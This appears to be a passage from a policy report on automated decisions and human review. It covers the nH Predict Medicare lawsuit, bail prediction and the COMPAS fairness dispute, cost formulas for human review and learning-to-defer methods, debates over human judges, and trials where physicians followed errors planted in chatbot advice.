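UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a planning tool that helps staff arrange home care and equipment before a patient is discharged. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 physicians, who decides it on Medicare's criteria without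 relying on the tool. The company also says coordinators have not used nH Predict to review requests for admission since May 2023.

Even on this account, the prediction can affect a patient's coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether the patient still needs care, and an earlier check means payment could end sooner. This is much less serious than software issuing denials, but it gives the tool some influence over whose case a physician examines and when.

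The court has not decided which account is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code. The order left whether the tool made coverage decisions to be decided at a later stage.

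The same order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, it is unclear which of them caused the increase.

In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the magistrate judge extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose further changes to the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The judge also let UnitedHealth amend its answer, and the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

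Other insurers face similar lawsuits. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action, and that a complaint against Cigna alleges its doctors denied claims in batches at about one per second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the Cigna patients asked a California federal court in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

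### What appeals reveal about denied care

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, out of 10,000 patients denied coverage, about 20 appealed and 18 won. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% may be far too high an estimate for the rest.

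*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), gives better figures on denials. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. The organisations denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the organisations reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for organisations that reviewed requests themselves. Appeals against naviHealth's denials succeeded 97% of the time.

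For every 1,000 requests, naviHealth denied about 140. If patients appealed those denials at the overall rate of 18%, they filed about 25 appeals and won about 24. The plans therefore later judged about 17% of the denials to be wrong. The true share could be anywhere from that to nearly 100%, because patients did not appeal the other 115. Patients who could not wait for an appeal may have gone home or paid for the care themselves.

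These official figures are not evidence about nH Predict. The inspector general's summary does not name any algorithm, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission requests a year earlier. If the company is also right that only physicians issue denials, then people made these decisions, and nearly all of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. HHS OIG also found that plans denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else, and recommended that Medicare's administrators find out why.

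### The case for prediction in bail decisions

One problem with having humans make these decisions is that they sometimes make them badly. The strongest evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City judges who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. State law required the judges to base that decision on the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

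The researchers trained a model on cases from 2008 to 2013, using the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In simulations, releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk first cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. They also found that the model could achieve gains while reducing the racial disparity among those jailed.

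Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers also built a second model that imitated the judges' usual choices, and it did better than the judges. This suggests that much of the problem was inconsistency. Whatever judges noticed in the courtroom that was missing from the records seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

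Any such comparison has a serious difficulty, which the researchers call the selective labels problem. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The judges may have had good reasons for jailing them that are not in the data.

The researchers addressed part of this by using differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 people and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The model can choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge.

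This comparison can only test jailing more people. Much of the promised reduction in jailing comes from releasing defendants whom even lenient judges would have jailed, and the researchers had to assume that these defendants would behave like released defendants with comparable records. It is therefore reasonable to treat some gain as well supported and the 41.9% figure as optimistic.

The study also measures success mainly by court appearances. A judge might reasonably release a slightly riskier defendant who is the only carer for a child, but the simulation would count that as a mistake. Because nobody used the model on real defendants, the study doesn't show what would happen if judges could see its predictions and overrule them.

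### COMPAS and the dispute over equal error rates

American courts already use simpler risk scores, and the dispute over one of them, COMPAS, shows that even an accurate score can treat groups differently. COMPAS, sold by a company then called Northpointe, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire and their criminal record. Race is not an input. Judges in Broward County, Florida, could consult the score when deciding on pretrial release, which makes it decision support.

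In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but disagreed about which error rates should be equal.

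A hypothetical example shows why a score usually cannot satisfy both. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and police rearrest 500 from group A and 300 from group B within two years.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that proved right | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
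| Not rearrested, but rated high risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet a person in group A who would not have been rearrested is more than twice as likely to get one, which was ProPublica's complaint. Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × sensitivity

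Here p is the share of the group who are rearrested and v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right. If p differs between the groups while v and sensitivity are the same, the false positive rates must differ, unless the predictor produces no false positives.

A court could set a higher cut-off for group A to lower its false positive rate, but it would then release a person from group A and jail someone from group B with the same score. Human judges face the same conflict, though they rarely record the numbers needed to see it.

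Which rate matters more depends on what the score is for. A judge deciding how much weight to give a high-risk rating needs it to be equally reliable for everyone. When the result is jail, ProPublica's measure matters more morally, because it counts the people who would be jailed even though they did not go on to offend. Neither measure solves the problem that rearrest is not the same as reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in p reflects policing.

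### Why the errors last

A faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case it covers, whereas a careless official's mistakes are scattered, and a colleague might decide the same case differently. HMRC's Child Benefit rollout stopped payments to thousands of eligible families within about two months. The scheme's speed made it attractive, but also meant that the damage was widespread before complaints could slow the rollout.

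The organisations then left it to the people affected to prove them wrong. Australians had to find old payslips, Michigan claimants had ten days to answer a message they might not have seen, and Dutch parents had to account for every part of their childcare costs. Organisations can defend placing the burden of proof on a person who holds the only evidence, but this is harder to defend when an official could have telephoned an employer. The burden is worst for people who are ill, have moved house or struggle with official letters, because a system that treats silence as an admission will make more mistakes about them.

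Appealing also takes more time than many people have. Martin spent a year and a half on her case, and a patient who needs nursing care this week cannot wait until next month for a ruling. The organisation can lose nearly every appeal and still gain financially if few people appeal, because it keeps the money it withheld from everyone else.

This makes the organisation's figures misleading. Uncontested errors appear in its accounts as savings or recovered debts, while successful appeals look like rare exceptions. The selective labels problem in bail is similar. Courts can see when a released defendant misses a hearing, but they cannot see whether a jailed defendant would have attended.

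Checking a random sample of uncontested decisions would correct this with little effort. If independent doctors re-examined 100 of the denials that patients had not appealed, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about 10 percentage points. Michigan would have needed even less precision. At the error rate the state later found, a check of 100 of the computer's first fraud findings in October 2013 would have turned up about 93 errors.

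## Working out when human review is worth requiring

Checking 100 of the Michigan fraud findings would have given the agency an estimate of its error rate. An organisation needs that number first when it decides how much review to pay for. It also needs to know how much harm an error does, what a review costs, and how often reviewers would correct the system or wrongly overrule it.

### The value of one review

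Reviewing a case is worth the cost when:

H × (p₀ − p₁) > C

- H is the harm that one wrong decision does.
- p₀ is the probability that the decision is wrong if nobody reviews it.
- p₁ is the probability that it is wrong after a review.
- C is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay.

H and C have to be in the same unit, usually money. A rough figure is often enough, though nobody can put an exact price on a missed tumour or a month without income. For example, a flawed recipe in the Ginkgo experiment wasted about 20 cents' worth of mixture, which is less than the cost of one minute of a scientist's time.

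Requiring review also takes time that reviewers could spend on other work. Suppose the Norwegian screening programme let software clear the 70% of scans with the lowest scores. If one radiologist read those scans too, at the average of 39 seconds that German radiologists spent on scans tagged normal, the reading would take about 76 hours for every 10,000 women screened and find, at best, about one cancer. The programme would have to consider whether the radiologist could find more cancers by spending those hours on the higher-scoring scans.

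It is easy to assume that a second look can only help. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes mandatory human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate such systems. But a reviewer can also overturn a decision that was right. The table follows 10,000 decisions past an invented reviewer who corrects 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct decisions. (Measurements of real reviewers come in the next section.)

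| | System wrong in 1% of cases | System wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 160 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | About 50 | 48 |
| Errors after review | About 110 | 288 |

With the more accurate system, review makes the overall result slightly worse, and would do so even if it were free. The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but in the first she has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct decisions that she could change by mistake.

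To find the break-even point, let e be the system's error rate, a the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. Review lowers the error rate by a × e − b × (1 − e), which is zero when:

e = b ÷ (a + b) = 0.005 ÷ 0.405 ≈ 1.2%

When the error rate is above 1.2%, review removes more errors than it adds. At a 4% error rate, it removes a net 112 errors per 10,000 cases, so it is worth the money only if the harm from an error (H) is at least 89 times the cost of a review (C). If a review costs £10, an error has to do about £890 of harm.

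A better reviewer greatly lowers the break-even point. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the system's errors and overturns only 0.1% of its correct decisions reduces total errors whenever the system is wrong in more than about 0.12% of cases. Such a reviewer usually needs information the system lacks, for example from a second record or a phone call to the employer.

So far the sum treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a benefits office reviews only its decisions to stop a payment. Each error the reviewer corrects would have left an eligible family without income, and each error she adds lets an ineligible family keep the money. If the first is ten times as harmful, the break-even rate falls to:

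b ÷ (10a + b) ≈ 0.12%

At a 1% error rate, her 40 corrections now count for as much as 400 of the errors she adds, and she adds only 50. The review is therefore worth having if it is cheap enough, even though it increases the total number of errors.

If the errors that review adds are ten times as harmful as the ones it corrects, the break-even rate rises to about 11%. This applies to a radiologist who reviews the software's alerts, because dismissing a true alert is much worse than letting a false one through. But most alerts in screening are false (86% in the invented clinic at the start of this report), which is well above the break-even rate, so reviewing them passes the test.

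### Passing only some cases to a person

At a 4% error rate, the reviewer reads 10,000 cases to remove 112 errors. She would have less to read if she saw only the cases that the system is likely to get wrong.

Engineers have had a rule for this since Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule that a system should abstain when its expected loss from deciding is greater than the cost of abstaining. Let q be the probability that the system is right, and c the cost of a human review divided by the cost of an error. As a share of the cost of an error, deciding costs 1 − q on average and deferring costs c, so the system should defer when q is below 1 − c. If an error costs £200 and a review £10, c is 5%, and the system should decide alone only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

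Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to deferral, although a person may be very good at some cases and poor at others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) accounts for this with a method called learning to defer. The method trains one function to answer and another to decide whether the model or the expert answers. It counts both the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

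Consulting an expert is rarely free. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at α if the expert is wrong, plus β in every case. If an error by the model also costs α, deferral pays when:

α × (probability that the model is wrong − probability that the expert is wrong) > β

This is the formula for the value of a review, with α in place of H and β in place of C.

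One of the two rules can send a case to the expert when the other does not. In the invented cases below, the expert's time costs 5% as much as an error, and the expert is wrong 5% of the time on average. A designer using Chow's rule might therefore set c at 10% to cover both.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
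| 1 | 92% | 99% | Model decides | Expert decides |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | Expert decides | Model decides |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | Expert decides | Expert decides |

In case 2, the model is unsure, but the expert would probably do worse. This might happen in a benefits office when a claim depends on a long calculation and the official reviewing it is tired.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. In one of their examples, a simple model cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert is always right about the larger group. Training the model alone produces a compromise that fits neither group well. If developers train the model and the rule together, the model can fit the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the expert. The expert would then handle at least half the cases, which would be expensive in practice, and the example leaves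 out the cost of her time.

### CoDoC and later medical tests

Hospitals often cannot retrain the software they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system for this situation whose developers were mostly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC does not use the medical image. It needs only the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to estimate whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right at each possible score. For a new patient, it typically accepts the software's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician when the score is in between.

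Someone still has to choose how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm, because CoDoC uses that weight in its estimate. With few confirmed cancers, many pairs of cut-offs do equally well on past cases but may differ on new ones. The developers therefore smoothed the data before setting the range for deferral.

They tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres and compared it with the usual two readers and an arbitrator. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, which means about 8 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. By these rounded figures, false alarms fell by about a fifth, though the paper's summary gives 25%. Clinicians' workload fell by 66%. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say CoDoC achieved this "without missing any true positives". That phrase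 is easy to misread, because sensitivity was only about 68%. CoDoC missed nearly a third of the cancers that doctors confirmed within 39 months, about the same share as the human readers.

The study used only historical records, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only doubtful cases. Two recent papers suggest that this limitation matters.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral can greatly change the mix of cases a person sees. They trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, only 3% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the system could pass 10% of all cases to a person, it passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. They also asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies that a model had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced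 mix, perhaps because a long run of identical answers made them doubt their judgement. The participants were not experts and the task was not medical, but the result undermines a common assumption in research on deferral, that a person's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends.

Reviewers' accuracy also varies with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% by late morning. In the worked example, a reviewer who begins to overturn 1% of correct decisions instead of 0.5% raises the break-even error rate from 1.2% to 2.4%. Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks an expert's recent record and sends the expert fewer cases when it worsens. The system did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated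 experts. In cancer screening, though, a missed tumour might not be discovered for two years, which is too late for the system to respond to a decline that lasted one morning.

Another option is to defer the case to an expert and show them the software's output. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help.

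| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with AI help, on every case | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Deferral with AI help as a third option | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer brought no improvement here. The three-way version improved results a lot while deferring only 38% of cases, but it did equally well when the only information it had about a case was the disease in question. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed list that assigns some diseases to the software and others to a radiologist. The data set is small, and the researchers had to pool the readings into one average radiologist, so no real doctor achieved these figures.

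Most of this research also assumes the expert is available. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a method for glaucoma screening, first works out which specialists can take a case and then divides the work among them.

### When the system is confidently wrong

All these methods depend on an estimate of how likely the system is to be right. Suppose a system estimates a 99% chance of being right in each of 5,000 cases, but only 95% of its answers are correct. Its operators would expect 50 errors, but there would be 250. Under Chow's rule with c at 5%, the system decides all of these cases itself, so no reviewer sees any of the 250 errors.

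*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and deferrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. This helps if the system is overconfident about one class in particular and its developers know this. CoDoC deals with overconfidence more directly by comparing scores with real diagnoses. But CoDoC's developers found that for two of five commercial tuberculosis products, no deferral rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement.

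The 12 Norwegian cancers that two radiologists had both suspected received AI scores among the lowest 70%. A rule that sent only scans with middling scores to radiologists would have kept them from seeing those 12.

Fixed rules are worse in this respect because they produce no estimate of confidence. Robodebt's averaging gave an exact figure every time, however irregular the person's work had been. The signal to defer to a human has to come from outside such a system, for example from a conflict between two records or an unanswered letter. Designers can only write such signals for problems they have thought of, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone.

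### What an average leaves out

The formula works with averages, and some of what matters to the people affected disappears in them.

H depends heavily on how long an error lasts. If a family wrongly loses £60 a week, reviews cost £10 each and the error rate is 4%, prior review pays for itself only if the error does about £890 of harm, which is 15 weeks of lost payments. If an appeal restores the money within days, the office could reasonably skip prior review and spend the money on answering appeals faster. But the harm does not grow evenly, because a family may be able to borrow to get through the first missed week and still lose its home after the fifteenth. Nothing like a successful appeal can undo two years of tumour growth, so the case for checking beforehand is much stronger there.

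An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or happen all at once. One office makes 100 scattered mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Another adopts a new rule that has a 1% chance of being wrong in all 10,000 cases. The expected number of errors is 100 in both offices, but they need different kinds of review. The first may need someone to look at individual cases. In the second, an official who checked 20 cases before launch would almost certainly discover a faulty rule, and checking the other 9,980 would add nothing. Each error also does more damage when many happen together, because an appeals office that can handle 100 families a year will keep 10,000 waiting.

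Errors may fall far more often on some groups than on others. The next table uses the same 10,000 decisions, 1% error rate and reviewer as the first example, but separates people with steady earnings from those with irregular earnings.

| | Steady earnings | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| System's errors | 45 (0.5%) | 55 (5.5%) |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 18 | 22 |
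| Errors the reviewer adds | 45 | 5 |

Reviewing everyone adds about 10 errors overall, so an office that looked only at the average would drop the review. Reviewing only people with irregular earnings removes 17 errors. The office can justify choosing people this way because irregular earnings cause the errors. It could not defend choosing them by nationality, as the Dutch tax authority's model did.

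Other losses have no obvious place in the formula. People want to know why a decision went against them, and to have someone who must answer for it, whatever the error rate. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes to judge a rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. The last two correspond to p₀ and H, as long as the organisation estimates them for the person in question and not for the average claimant. The first has no obvious counterpart in the formula, because a rule can be right 99% of the time and still ignore the one fact that makes this claimant unlike the rest.

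### Whether outcomes alone should decide

Some would respond that none of this should count unless it changes how people fare. A defendant who waits in jail because a judge was inconsistent gains nothing from having a human judge. On this view, if software makes fewer harmful errors than people do, an organisation that keeps people in charge is choosing to hurt someone.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives evidence on this side beyond the New York bail study. One example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. According to Huq, Flint,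 Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then made the decisions found far fewer defective pipes.

The Flint case is the most convincing, because digging up a pipe shows whether it is defective. Sentencing is harder to assess. Two judges may give different sentences because one is careless or because they disagree about what punishment is for, and Huq accepts that a disparity alone does not prove a fault.

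Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that leaving out the rest changes what is being decided. The New York bail model, for example, did not include whether a defendant was a child's only carer. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reasonably answer that the child's welfare is also an outcome and should be included in the calculation. But somebody then has to decide how much weight to give the child's welfare relative to missed hearings.

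Solove and Matsumi add that people often review an algorithm's output badly. If both points are right, the remedy is to leave certain decisions to people from the start, because a reviewer at the end of an automated process would add little.

### Whether some decisions require a human judge

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a reason to keep human judges even if machines could judge perfectly. They accept that people still catch some errors that software misses, but expect this advantage to fade. They base their own argument on equality between citizens. In a democracy, they say, anyone who judges others should also be open to judgment, so that the two could in principle change places. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, but a conviction would not harm a machine. They therefore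 think the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it also has robot defendants.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role-reversibility to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. A judge who can imagine herself as the defendant can decide that the rules would be too harsh in a particular case. They hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

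Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ability to change places matters because of what it achieves, and that a legal system with AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. Role-reversal would then be necessary for human judges but not for every judge. For example, a legislature might have to live under the sentencing rules it wrote for a machine. But its members would be accepting a rule in advance, and mercy usually means setting a rule aside after hearing from the person being sentenced.

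In practice, a judge is unlikely ever to spend a night in the cells waiting for a bail hearing, so the reversal of roles is often only theoretical. And if human judges make more mistakes than a machine, requiring a human decision keeps some defendants in jail whom the machine would have released.

The argument is strongest for criminal trials, where it began, and grows weaker as a decision comes closer to a question of fact. A radiologist could become a patient herself, but reading a scan leaves no room for mercy, and the woman being screened mainly wants the right answer. Stopping a benefit falls in between. Whether a family left the country for more than 12 weeks is a question of fact, but deciding whether to demand every pound back from a mother who stayed abroad to nurse a dying parent takes judgment.

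Where the argument does apply, it also rules out token review, because an official who signs a list of denials unread has judged nobody.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing (a later section sets out its terms). Huq argues that, where a machine is suitable at all, people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, for whom it means, for example, that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. At a minimum, Huq wants a tool not to rely on flawed training data and to meet the normal standards of its industry. He wants courts to be able to enforce these requirements, along with rules on due process, privacy and equality.

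His case against individual human review rests partly on the arithmetic of added errors. He then considers a narrower right, under which only people who lose out could appeal, and perhaps only those whose scores were close to the cut-off. He has several objections even to this:

- The people who appeal may not be the people with good cases. Money and education could predict who appeals better than merit does.
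- Reversing a correct decision has costs, such as a violent crime by a defendant whom the machine had rightly kept in jail.
- If the law lists the facts that count, a new fact from the claimant makes no difference.
- If the system lacks an important fact about many people, the organisation should add it to the system, and case-by-case corrections may delay that repair.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* illustrates the first objection with school grades. If mostly wealthy parents contest low grades their children deserved, and human reviewers give in, appeals will increase the number of wrong grades.

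This is a real danger, but its size varies with the decision. With the Medicare denials in the previous section, too few appeals seem to have been a bigger problem than too many undeserving ones. Limiting appeals to scores near the cut-off would also exclude people whose scores are far from it because of an error. For example, a woman whose file contains someone else's criminal record could score far above the cut-off and be refused an appeal, even though she needs a human to review her case.

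Good calibration also doesn't settle what makes a system fair. COMPAS was calibrated for Black and white defendants in roughly the statistical sense, but its false positive rates still differed between the two groups. Huq says more work is needed on what equality requires of an algorithm, so his proposed right does not resolve this dispute.

Huq's proposal is more limited than its title may suggest. He would not use machines where there is too little data, where nothing measurable captures what the decision is about, or where the decision has a moral element. That last exclusion covers much of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want to protect. The two sides therefore disagree less about criminal trials than about bail, welfare and other decisions made in large numbers, which Huq considers suitable for prediction.

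For those decisions, Robodebt is mixed evidence for Huq's view. The tribunal rulings against income averaging did not stop the scheme, which is what he would expect of individual review. But they were also early evidence that the method was wrong, and Huq allows that individual cases can help to diagnose a faulty system. If the department had been obliged to act on those rulings, each appeal could have helped one person at once and the other debtors soon afterwards.

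## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The worked examples in the previous section used a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 40% of a system's errors. Researchers have measured real reviewers mostly in medicine, where they can plant a mistake in a system's advice and see whether doctors follow it. Doctors often follow wrong advice, even after training in how the software fails. When a system is more accurate than the people working with it, the people and the system together do worse, on average, than the system alone.

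### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Reviewers may act on a wrong output, as when a benefits officer approves a debt that doesn't exist. They may also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. The second kind is harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again.

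Even diligent reviewers can make both mistakes. If a system is right in 99% of cases, an official who approves everything is also right in 99% of cases, and she learns from experience to see checking as a waste of time. Few people could also stay fully alert for long when errors are this rare. In the German screening study, radiologists with AI spent about 83 hours reading scans tagged normal for each cancer they found in them.

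Time pressure makes errors harder to catch, because a reviewer in a hurry can check only that a file looks normal. The Cigna complaint alleges a rate of about one denial per second, which is too fast for a reviewer to read a file.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their final one. In the Robodebt example, averaging the woman's earnings produced a false debt of A$5,525. An official who starts from that figure is likely to ask whether it could be right, and nothing in the annual tax record would show that it was wrong. If the official first works out the debt from the payslips, she gets zero and knows that something is wrong.

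An organisation can also make disagreement risky. An official who approves a wrong decision can say that the system recommended it, but one who overrules a correct decision has to take the blame herself. Suppose her manager treats a wrongful overruling as ten times as serious as a wrongful approval. If p is her estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, she protects herself by overruling it only when:

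p > 10 × (1 − p), which means p > 91%

She will therefore approve a decision she is 80% sure is wrong. If UnitedHealth's managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the prediction, as STAT reported, they gave staff a similar reason not to disagree with it.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The software alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it less weight than it deserved. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the software was confident, and did harm when the software was unsure. The Kenyan clinical officers may also have given AI Consult too little weight. Reviewers therefore need to know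 which outputs to doubt, since telling them to be more sceptical in general could make matters worse.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested for automation bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

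Half of the physicians received the model's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three other physicians scored the participants' answers without knowing which group each came from.

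| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Flawed advice on three cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Some of those correct answers may have come from physicians who never saw the flawed advice, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Time pressure is unlikely to fully explain the missed errors, as the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case.

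The result may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than a particular tendency to trust machines. To settle this, a trial would need another group of doctors who receive the same flawed text but believe a human colleague wrote it. If their scores fell just as far, the problem would be trust in written advice generally.

A third group with no advice would also be useful. The comparison group in Pakistan had sound advice, which probably raised its scores, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. Without the third group, nobody can tell whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done alone.

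For a hospital, the objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. Wrong advice led to wrong diagnoses whatever the reason, but a warning about AI would do little to help doctors who believe any advice that reads like a consultant's letter.

The trial was small and had planted errors in half of its cases, far more than a hospital would accept from a working system. The result could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Physicians who notice one planted error may become suspicious of the other recommendations, while a doctor who has seen 200 good ones in a row has little reason to doubt the next.

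### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

Since training had not been enough, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried adding warnings in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases for all of them. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average from three language models of different families.

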